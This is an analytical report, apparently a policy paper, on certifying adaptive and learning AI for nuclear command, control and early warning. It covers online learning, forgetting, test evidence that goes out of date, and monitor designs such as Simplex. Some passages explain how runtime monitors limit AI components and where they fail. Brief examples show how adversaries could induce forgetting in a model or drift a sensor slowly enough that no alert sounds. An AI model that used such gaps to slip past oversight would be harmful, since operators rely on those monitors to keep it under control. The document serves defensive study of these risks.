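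Finally, a supplier can replace the model. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for arrangements that let it deploy vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes the 30-day timeline as a mandate. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that Microsoft, by comparison, took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its Top Secret government cloud. None of these accounts mentions NC3, but the policy could affect the office and intelligence tools whose output reaches nuclear planners.

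The speeds in this table are typical of each kind of adaptation and do not describe any known nuclear system.

| Kind of adaptation | What changes | How fast | Yesterday's explanation | Yesterday's test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting estimates under fixed rules | Internal estimates | With every measurement | The formula still applies, with new numbers | Valid while the filter's assumptions hold |
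| Scheduled retraining | Parameters | Every few months | Valid until the next version | Valid until the next version, if conditions stay similar |
| Online learning | Parameters, during operation | Seconds to hours | May already be wrong | Weaker after each update |
| Memory or context | Stored notes, instructions, available documents | With each task or shift | Valid only for the same memory and context | Weaker as the memory grows, with no new version to signal it |
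| Supplier replaces the model | Potentially everything | At once, perhaps several times a year | No longer valid | Testers must repeat them |

### How the reason can change while the score stays the same

Most online learning uses some form of this update:

θ(*t*+1) = θ(*t*) − η∇*L*

Here θ(*t*) is the list of parameters at step *t*, and *L* is the loss, which measures the model's error on the latest data. The gradient ∇*L* shows how *L* would change if each parameter increased slightly, and η sets the size of each update. Subtracting the gradient moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error.

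A model with two parameters shows what this does to an explanation. Suppose it scores each hot spot as

score = *w*₁ × (bright) + *w*₂ × (inside a silo field)

where each input is 1 if true and 0 if false, and a score of 0.5 triggers an alert. In the morning, *w*₁ is 0.6 and *w*₂ is 0.2. A bright spot inside a silo field therefore scores 0.80, mostly because it is bright.

Let *L* be half the squared difference between the score and the correct answer, and let η be 0.1. A bright brush fire outside the silo fields scores 0.60 when the correct answer is 0, so the update lowers *w*₁ by 0.1 × 0.60, to 0.54. After ten such fires, *w*₁ is about 0.21. Seven faint launches inside silo fields raise *w*₂ to about 0.62 by the same rule.

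That evening, a bright spot inside a silo field scores 0.83. The officer sees almost the same score as in the morning, but it now depends mainly on location. The morning's explanation, that the spot scored highly because it was bright, is no longer faithful.

After an update to a system with two parameters, anyone could look up the new values. A deep network may have millions of parameters, so engineers would have to rerun their explanation method each time, along with the tests of whether its explanations are faithful.

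### Forgetting, corrupted data and feedback

Training on the ten brush fires also made the model worse at detecting some launches. A bright launch from a truck on a road outside the silo fields would have scored 0.60 in the morning and triggered an alert, but by evening it would score 0.21 and trigger none. Researchers call this forgetting. It happens because *L* measures error only on the latest data, so the update does nothing to preserve what the model learned from earlier examples.

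Forgetting varies greatly between methods. *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (2022) describes image recognisers that learned from photographs and then adapted to paintings, clip art and sketches. The researchers repeated the sequence many times and tested a copy of the model on the original photographs after each round. Forgetting accelerated over the rounds with a method called TENT, but grew slowly and steadily with another, CoTTA.

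Results for radar images are more encouraging. *IncSAR* (2024) presents a target-recognition method that learns two new classes at a time without keeping the old images. Its performance dropped by 0.78% as the number of classes increased, compared with 3.05% for a competing method. However, a missile-warning network is most likely to forget events that rarely or never appear in new data. It could learn from fires and test launches for years without any data from a mass attack to correct it.

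An enemy could deliberately cause forgetting by lighting ten bright fires before launching from a road. Every fire would be labeled correctly, so engineers who checked the labels would find nothing wrong. Feldman and colleagues claim that more adaptable classifiers are, in general, easier to manipulate, but they do not measure the effect.

Feedback occurs when a system learns from outcomes that its own output has influenced. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, and if the treatment works, the patient's record makes the warning look mistaken. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would have deteriorated without treatment, and treatment prevents this in 40 of them. Only 40 deteriorate, so a model that correctly put the risk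 at 80% appears to have overestimated it by a factor of two. A model retrained on these records would learn to give lower risk scores to patients who need treatment.

Strategic warning could have the same problem. If a government disperses its bombers after software warns that a rival is preparing to attack, and no attack follows, the record doesn't show whether the warning was false or the dispersal deterred the attack.

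The feedback is more direct when nobody can label the data in time and the network learns from its own predictions. TENT does this by reducing the network's uncertainty, which it measures as entropy:

*L* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability the network assigns to each class, and the sum is over all classes. *L* falls as the network becomes more confident, whether or not it is right. A network that classified every hot spot as a fire with complete certainty would have a loss of zero, the lowest possible.

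*RDumb* (2023) reports that all the methods then available for adapting a network during use eventually performed worse, in some settings, than a network that never adapted. Resetting the network to its original parameters at intervals avoided this decline and gave better results. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) also describes errors accumulating until a network predicts only a few classes for all inputs, but adds that a full reset erases useful knowledge.

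*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), however, reports no sustained fall in accuracy for any of three methods, including TENT, that adapted to 256 batches of images with six kinds of distortion and no resets. TENT's accuracy on images with random noise rose from 74.37% to 76.37% after 160 batches of other distortions. But a warning system that updated once a minute would make 256 updates in a little over four hours, so the test is weak evidence of how such a system would perform over months of continuous service.

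### A readable rule that hides a failing sensor

Adaptation can do harm even when the rule is simple enough for anyone to follow. Suppose an infrared sensor normally reads 100 units. The software keeps an estimate of the background, *b*, and gives an alert if a reading, *r*, is at least 20 units above it. After each comparison, it moves the estimate 10% of the way to the reading:

*b*(*t*) = *b*(*t*−1) + 0.1 × [*r*(*t*) − *b*(*t*−1)]

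This is the Kalman filter's update with *K* fixed at 0.1. It is a sensible way to ignore slow changes, such as the ground warming after sunrise.

Now the sensor starts to fail, and its reading rises by 1 unit per step. The gap between the reading and the estimated background grows at first, but the estimate rises faster as the gap widens. When the gap reaches 10, the estimate rises by a tenth of that, or 1 unit per step, the same rate as the reading. The gap stays at 10, and no alert sounds. A fixed limit that alerts above 120 would catch the fault at step 21.

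| Step | Reading | Background estimate | Gap | Adaptive alert (gap of 20) | Fixed alert (above 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 100.0 | 1.0 | No | No |
| 10 | 110 | 103.5 | 6.5 | No | No |
| 21 | 121 | 112.1 | 8.9 | No | Yes |
| 50 | 150 | 140.1 | 9.9 | No | Yes |
| 90 | 190 | 180.0 | 10.0 | No | Yes |

An officer who checked the system at step 50 would see a reading of 150, a background of 140.1 and a gap well below 20. She would correctly conclude that the software was following its rule. The explanation is faithful, but she would also need to know that the background had been 100 at step 0.

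The fault eventually stops the system from detecting launches. If the sensor cannot read above 200, even the brightest launch cannot raise the reading 20 units above the background from step 90 onwards. With the fixed limit, the crew would have received a warning 69 steps earlier.

With these settings, the gap settles at ten times the drift per step, so the software misses any steady drift of 2 units per step or less. An enemy able to heat the scene that slowly could exploit this weakness.

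The fixed limit, however, gives a false alarm at step 21 if the ground really does warm by 1 unit per step, while the adaptive rule correctly gives none. The readings are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses this sensor alone can tell them apart, though a rule that also uses a second sensor could.

### How test evidence expires

The software's version number would have stayed the same throughout the sensor's failure, so a version audit would have found nothing wrong. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar problem in AI agents. An agent combines a language model with software that lets it use tools, store notes and take several steps towards a goal. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options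 to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 documents, mainly on American, British and NATO practice, and extracted 240 ways of testing military AI. They identified eight assumptions that underlie these practices and that agents weaken. One, which they call evidence currency, is that test results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system, which triggers new tests.

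Their example is an agent that tracks ships for a naval task group. When one officer relieves another, the agent passes on its picture of the area, which mixes sensor observations with the agent's own inferences without marking which is which. Those inferences affect its later output, although they did not exist when testers approved the system. Nobody has changed the model or the software, so nothing prompts a new test, and the official records still describe the approved configuration. Erasing the agent's memory would keep the test results valid but defeat the agent's purpose.

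An agent that summarizes missile-brigade movements for a nuclear planning staff might conclude one week that a brigade is on exercise, then treat that conclusion as an established fact in the next week's summary. Planners could not reproduce the second summary from that week's reports alone.

Another assumption is that repeated tests are independent samples from a stable process. An agent's early choices affect its later ones, so small differences between runs can build up. If each step had a 99% chance of matching the reference run, about 60% of 50-step runs would match it at every step. A further assumption is that the objective stays fixed. An agent may change its priorities because it received new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the two can look the same from outside.

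Random variation also makes real changes hard to detect. Testers would need about 680 runs before a change and 680 after it to establish, with the usual statistical confidence, that an agent's success rate had fallen from 90% to 85%. They could run copies in parallel, but only if someone had saved the agent's memory from both dates. Richard and colleagues cite a study of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents, in which the reported effects of seven designs were smaller than the variation between runs.

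They explain persuasively how evidence could expire, but they don't show how often it does. They inferred most of the problems from the properties of agents and did not test any agent in a command centre. They also excluded rule-based systems and conventional machine learning, and acknowledge that classified programmes may already address some of the gaps. They conclude that approval to field an agent should be "a continuing act", with defined conditions for expiry. This follows even if the changes that make evidence expire are rare, because the usual records would not reveal them.

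Evidence about a frozen model can also become outdated, or be too optimistic from the start. *DEPLOYR* describes 12 hospital models whose developers tested them on past records and then ran them silently on live data. Their AUROC was generally several percentage points lower on the live data. Possible reasons include changes in the data and the use of some archived information that was not available in real time. A warning model that did well on recorded launches could similarly lose accuracy if a radar report arrived late.

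### Three conflicts that people often treat as one

Feldman and colleagues describe a tension between trustworthy, predictable systems and responsive, dynamic ones. This tension combines three conflicts, and a system can have one without the others.

Accuracy conflicts with readability for raw infrared video, but perhaps not for radar tracks. Adaptation does not cause this conflict, because a frozen deep network is as hard to read as one that keeps learning, and anyone can read the background rule even though it adapts at every step.

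When an officer has to judge an unfamiliar output within a minute or two, the need for speed conflicts with the time an explanation takes. This conflict largely disappears if people can examine the rules beforehand. Feldman and colleagues describe how, on ships with the Aegis combat system, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission before each deployment and prepares sets of automated behaviours that the captain can later activate. The crew therefore does not need to debate the reasons for each setting during an attack.

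An explanation can also come later if a mistake is easy to reverse. Software that sends a message by an unusual route can record why the route was chosen, for engineers to read afterwards, as long as the message arrives. But Hays warns that automatic rerouting could cut out key decision-makers and cause a partial "de-facto devolution" of authority. A later explanation would not help if someone had already acted on that authority. He also argues that NC3 should prioritize resilience over speed, partly because faster automation might bypass the sensors needed to confirm a warning.

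When an update alters the behaviour that testers measured, their earlier results may no longer apply. If a supplier replaced a warning model every 30 days and earlier results did not count, a version with no false alarms in that time could still, by the rule of three, have a false-alarm rate of up to 1 day in 10. With retraining every six months, the limit would be about 1 day in 60, still far above the 1 in 10,000 in the earlier example. Tests before fielding would lower these limits, and some of the old evidence would probably still apply, but engineers would have to show which parts.

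A Kalman filter mostly avoids this conflict because testers can examine its update rule and how the rule responds to changing inputs. The conflict remains when inputs change in ways the rule's designers did not expect, as with the failing sensor. The rule that hid that failure would have met a requirement for interpretable models. The naval agent's memory could still have changed its output under a policy that froze all parameters.

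## Ways to certify a system that has to be updated

Public American rules for nuclear weapon software allow updates but prohibit software that changes itself in service. They don't clearly cover the missile-warning network, and the rules for certifying command and control are classified. Engineers in medicine, aviation and nuclear power have four main ways to keep a changing system under control, and each could suit some nuclear command and control functions. A learned model that has to recognise an attack is still the hardest case, because its mistakes can look exactly like correct warnings.

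### Which software the nuclear rules cover

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards for nuclear weapons. The armed services must prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, deliberate unauthorised use, inadvertent use, and unauthorised access by physical or digital means. "Prevent" here means to minimise the possibility, without an absolute guarantee. The instruction, which does not mention AI, requires the services to certify software before nuclear operations begin and to keep evaluating it throughout the system's life.

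Its definition of a nuclear weapon system includes the weapon, the means of delivering it, and the supporting equipment, facilities, procedures and people. It refers readers to a classified directive for the safety of command and control. The public standards therefore apply to a computer that helps arm a bomb, but it is unclear whether they apply to one that reports incoming missiles.

The detailed rules are in a Department of the Air Force manual, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, last changed in August 2022). It covers software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release or authorise a weapon, to monitor its use, or to make it safe. That probably includes some equipment that receives launch orders, but the list does not include early warning.

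The manual also exempts aircraft mission-planning software from nuclear safety certification, because the operator shows human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. An AI tool that drafted the mission could therefore go uncertified, even if the operator entered the tool's coordinates without checking them.

These rules may soon change. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) reports that engineers were rewriting the manual in June 2025 and expected to publish it later that year. No new version appears to be public.

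### Self-changing code and independent checks

The manual says developers must design software that cannot modify its own instructions or those of another program. The Department of the Air Force also counts external parameters and data files as software, and it allows only certified configurations in the field. This weakens the case a contractor could argue for online learning, that it complies because it changes only a network's parameters. Verifiers can check a configuration by comparing the certified and fielded copies bit for bit, and after the ten brush fires in the earlier example, the two would no longer match. A Kalman filter would probably pass, because its estimates are ordinary working values.

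The manual also states that all source code, including computer-generated code, should be "intelligible and easily audited". This is the closest the public nuclear rules come to requiring interpretability, but it probably would not exclude a deep network. The code that runs a network is short and readable, but the network's parameters are hard to interpret. The manual never mentions machine learning, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have to understand the parameters as well. Its rule on commercial software is easier to apply. Developers must have the source code and review it fully, which would exclude a closed commercial language model.

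The amount of checking depends on what the software can affect. Software that can start or alter a command to ready, launch or release a weapon gets the most demanding review. An independent team checks that it does its job and nothing else, and looks for deliberate sabotage. Software that passes on targeting data gets an independent review without the search for sabotage. If a change to other software is unlikely to affect nuclear functions, the developers can rerun the existing tests themselves.

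Under the independence rules, developers and verifiers cannot belong to the same company, and developers must wait at least three years before hiring a former verifier onto the project. Verifiers also keep their test methods secret from the developers. This secrecy would be especially useful for machine learning, because developers who knew the test cases could train a network to pass them.

Under one provision on navigation, two independent sources that use different physical phenomena may not need an independent review, but the software that combines them would most likely need the most demanding one. By the same reasoning, a missile warning program that merges infrared and radar data should get more scrutiny than the software behind either sensor.

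The Department of the Air Force bars continuous delivery, in which developers release small updates as soon as automated tests pass, for software that can affect critical commands. Developers may update other software on the same weapon system this way if information flows only from the critical software to the rest. The safety office can still order a new review of the critical software once enough small changes have accumulated in the software around it.

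A program that forecasts maintenance fits this design well because it can read status data without sending anything back. A warning model could also comply if its output went only to a screen. This would protect the weapon's software, but not the people reading the screen.

### Freezing the model between approvals

The simplest of the four arrangements is a frozen model with scheduled re-approval. Engineers train each new version on data up to a cut-off date, then an independent team tests it and an authority approves it before it enters service. Most medical AI works this way.

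The STRATCOM instruction that Hayes obtained could serve as a template. The armed services first run enough tests to estimate a weapon system's reliability to a stated precision, then run enough each year to detect whether reliability has fallen by a set amount. A service that cannot run enough tests must request a waiver stating the risk, the decline the service could still detect, and its plans to reduce the risk. Hayes argues that AI in NC3 will need measures that this instruction lacks, including measures of algorithms' reliability.

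The main cost of freezing is that the model's data get old. If engineers start a new version every *T* days and approval takes *A* days, the newest training data are *A* days old when a version enters service and *A* + *T* days old when its successor replaces it. The average age is therefore

*A* + *T*/2

If a system is updated every 90 days and each update takes 60 days to approve, the version in use was submitted for approval an average of 105 days earlier (60 days for approval plus 45 days, half the interval between updates). If approval takes 10 days, the average is 55 days.

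| Days between updates | Days of approval | Average age of newest data | Greatest age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 105 days | 150 days |
| 45 | 60 | 82.5 days | 105 days |
| 90 | 10 | 55 days | 100 days |
| 45 | 10 | 32.5 days | 55 days |

Cutting a day from approval makes the data a day newer, twice the gain from cutting a day from the update interval. The same formula gives the average wait between the first recordings of a new booster and the day a model trained on them enters service. If a rival introduced one new booster a year, the model in service would lack data on it for about 29% of the year if approval took 60 days, and about 15% if it took 10.

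But a longer approval period also provides more evidence, because testers can run the new version silently on live data in the meantime. At the late Cold War rate of up to 600 launches a year, 60 days would provide about 99 launches, and a version that missed none of them could still have a miss rate of up to 3%. Ten days would provide about 16 launches, and the miss rate could be as high as about 17%. Old recordings would help with familiar boosters, but not with the new one.

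A hypothetical example shows how to compare these harms. Suppose one update in 20 contains a serious fault, and a 60-day review catches 95% of such faults while a 10-day review catches 70%. With four updates a year, each in service for 90 days, a faulty model would be in service for an average of 0.9 days a year under the longer review and 5.4 under the shorter one. If one new booster appears each year, the shorter review means 50 fewer days using a model that has no data on it, but 4.5 more days using a faulty model. The shorter review is better only if a day with a faulty model does less than about 11 times as much harm as a day with an outdated one.

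A long review looks easier to justify on these numbers, because the radar can still detect a booster that the infrared model doesn't recognise. During the review, engineers could add a temporary written rule that sends any hot spot with the new booster's burn time to an analyst. Reviewers could check that rule much faster than a retrained network.

### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new review from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA shorten the wait by approving a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. FDA guidance completed in December 2024 explains how this works for AI. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their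 risks and benefits. The device must keep its original purpose.

A plan for the infrared network might work as follows:

1. The developer lists the permitted changes, such as retraining on new launches recorded by the same type of satellite. A new type of satellite would need a full review.
2. The plan sets out who labels the data and which tests a new version must pass. An independent team holds the test recordings.
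3. The developer assesses what could go wrong. Retraining might make the network forget rare launches, so the tests include every old launch type.
4. The authority approves the plan once. Later versions that pass enter service without another full approval, and any version that fails stays out.

The plan could also test what the network's score depends on. For example, testers could move a recorded plume from a silo field to an empty road and require the score to stay nearly the same. This would catch an update that made the network rely more on location and less on brightness without changing its accuracy.

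This arrangement has statistical weaknesses. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer can submit 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The plan therefore needs a limit on attempts or a stricter pass mark for repeated ones. Small losses can also add up. If each update is allowed to detect 0.2 percentage points fewer launches than the last, ten updates could lower the detection rate by two points without any of them failing. Comparing each version with the original as well as its predecessor prevents this.

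The larger problem is that the developer has to foresee the change. Manufacturers can often predict that they will retrain a scanner on images from more hospitals, but a rival has a strong incentive to build a missile that nobody planned for. The plan's tests would also lack recordings of real attacks.

### A simple monitor around a complex component

Engineers can also let a complicated component operate while a much simpler one limits it. Lui Sha and colleagues developed a version of this design, called Simplex, in the 1990s. It has a high-performance controller that may be too complex to verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified thoroughly, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor predicts the state that the complex controller's next action would produce. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple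 controller takes over.

Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example of the underlying idea. Its normal flight controls use software written for that aircraft, while its backup uses the control laws of the older 747.

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have an automatic system that prevents crashes into the ground, and it shows what a monitor needs. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second and can pull up with a constant upward acceleration of 20 metres per second squared. Before it levels out it will lose

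*v*²/(2*a*) = 100²/(2 × 20) = 250 metres

The monitor takes over when the height above the ground falls to 250 metres plus a margin. It doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving, so it would work equally well with an unconscious pilot or a faulty neural network. Engineers can test the monitor thoroughly and would not have to repeat most of those tests each time they retrained the network.

The Department of the Air Force suggests a similar device for nuclear weapons. A small processor between the main computer and the weapon's critical functions would check for a regular "keep alive" message and switch those functions off if the message stopped. This works because a weapon has a known safe state, in which it cannot launch or detonate. Under the always/never rule, the device, like a lock, helps ensure that the weapon is never used by accident or without authorization, but makes it somewhat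 less certain that the weapon will always work when ordered.

A monitor could also work for message routing. A learning program might send each message by the fastest path through a damaged network, while simple software sent a copy by a fixed route and checked that everyone on a required list had acknowledged the message. If anyone had not acknowledged it within ten seconds, the software would return to the fixed routing plan and tell the operators. This would address Hays's concern that automatic rerouting might leave out key decision-makers, but it would not help if the damage had also cut the fixed routes.

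Richard and colleagues think that evidence might eventually support narrow claims about constraints that software enforces while an AI agent runs, such as a claim that the agent cannot send anything outside a planning staff. They consider broad claims about the behaviour of a whole agent system unsupported so far.

### Why a warning error is hard to monitor

All of these monitors need a definition of unsafe behaviour that software can check. For the F-16, it is flying too low to pull up in time. For a launch-warning model, it is issuing a false alert or missing a real attack. To detect either error, a monitor would have to determine whether an attack was under way, and a monitor that could do that would make the model unnecessary. The monitor would also have no safe fallback, because suppressing an alert could hide an attack and issuing one could start a war.

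Software can still check some conditions that make a warning less trustworthy. It can confirm that the sensors are working, reject physically impossible tracks and limit how far an adaptive estimate may move. In the earlier example of a failing infrared sensor, a monitor that reported any background above 120 units would have done so at step 30, which was 60 steps before the sensor could no longer register a launch.

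The same monitor would respond if the ground had really warmed. That matters less than with the fixed alert, because the message would send a technician to check a sensor instead of warning a commander of incoming missiles. A monitor can therefore be useful even if it can't determine whether an attack is real, provided that its response to a doubtful reading takes little effort and can be reversed.

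### A conventional channel beside the learning one

The last arrangement keeps a conventional system in service and runs the learning system beside it, each with its own processing and preferably its own sensors. Civil nuclear engineers use a related approach when they give a reactor's digital protection system a backup that works differently, so that one software fault cannot disable both.

Designers have to decide what happens when the channels disagree. Suppose a system of written rules misses 1% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days, while a learned model misses 0.5% and gives a false alarm on 0.2%. If their errors are independent, the results are:

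| When the crew receives an alert | Attacks missed | Days with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Either channel detects an attack | 0.005% | About 0.3% |
| Both channels detect an attack | About 1.5% | 0.0002% |

Neither rule is clearly better, since each reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. A reactor can use a version of the first rule because an unnecessary shutdown costs money but is usually safe, whereas an unnecessary missile alert has no comparably safe result. A warning centre would probably do better to show the two channels' results separately, so that the crew can see and investigate any disagreement. The conventional channel would also keep providing a clear, unchanging explanation while engineers updated the learned channel.

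As with two sensors, the calculation is wrong if the channels share a weakness. For example, if engineers used the written rules to label the network's training data, the network would learn to repeat the rules' mistakes. A crew may also stop paying attention to the conventional channel if the learned one is usually right.

The most serious objection is that the check is strongest for familiar missiles, where an adaptive system adds least. Engineers would add a learned model to detect missiles that the old rules miss, such as a hypersonic glide vehicle flying below 100 km. The conventional channel would give no alert for those missiles, so the crew could not treat the lack of an alert as evidence against an attack. A second physical sensor would be more useful than a second program, because a radar that can detect the glide vehicle provides new evidence whatever rule the software applies.

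### What civil regulators accept

Aviation regulators have started with models that no longer learn. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, and leaves learning in operation for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service, and also begins with the first kind.

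In experimental flights in the 2000s, NASA tested adaptive neural networks, which adjusted themselves as they flew, on a modified F-15 with conventional controls as a backup. Certifying such a system for airliners would require much more.

Nuclear regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published joint principles on AI in September 2024. They advise developers to consider the consequences of a failure and how much autonomy the AI has, and to rely on established safety engineering around the AI. The principles allow for AI in nuclear plants but do not approve any particular system.

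The FDA is the most flexible of these regulators, since its guidance lets a change plan include automatic updates as well as manual ones, but the manufacturer must still define the changes and their tests beforehand. None of these bodies appears to have approved unrestricted online learning for a function whose failure could kill many people. Their caution is weak evidence that such learning can never be safe, because they have had little experience with it. But a contractor proposing it for nuclear warning could not cite a civil precedent.

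### Which functions could take which arrangement

Hays's ranking of AI uses, described earlier, has three levels of risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* also separates uses by risk. It treats AI that models warhead ageing as a lower operational risk than AI for early warning or decision support.

The table extends Hays's ranking to other functions, based on how quickly an error could do harm and whether anyone could correct it. Those placements and all the arrangements are inferences.

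| Risk | Function | Possible arrangement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Carrying out a launch order | Fixed, certified software with no learned component | Slow to update |
| High | Classifying a launch or merging sensor data | Frozen model with full re-approval, shown beside a conventional channel | Out-of-date data; shared faults |
| Middle | Routing messages | Learning program inside a verified monitor | Damage may cut the fallback routes |
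| Middle | Summarising intelligence or drafting options | Frozen model with an advance change plan, links to sources and regular clearing of its memory | Errors that look plausible |
| Low | Forecasting maintenance | Advance change plan, possibly with online learning, and one-way data | Missed repairs if people stop inspecting |

A tool that summarises intelligence is hard to assign to a level. Planners usually have time to check its summaries, which suggests a middle level, but in a crisis it could shape what a president's advisers believe within minutes. A sensible rule would be to set the level by the most urgent use that the system permits. If the tool were approved only for routine planning, software could block its use in the conference where the president considers a response.

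The Federation's memo proposes that STRATCOM, DARPA, the nuclear weapons laboratories' parent agency and two Pentagon policy offices write a common framework for judging such risks. Testing would have to include red-team exercises and operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. This would help with the table's middle rows, where the risk depends more on how people use an output than on the model itself.

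Approving systems one at a time can still miss risks that arise between them. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, Isabelle Williams calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new generation of fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal 2022.

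Williams argues that AI may invalidate assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that people can adequately test them. She also points out that most developers of advanced AI don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expertise, and its AI developers would need security clearances.

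A periodic review, like any test of a changing system, goes out of date as the system changes. If reviews took place every three years and engineers updated the model every 90 days, about 12 versions would enter service between reviews. Reviewers would therefore learn more from examining the update process than from examining the latest version. They could pick several past updates at random and check what changed, which old test results engineers still relied on, and who had the authority to withdraw the model when those results expired.
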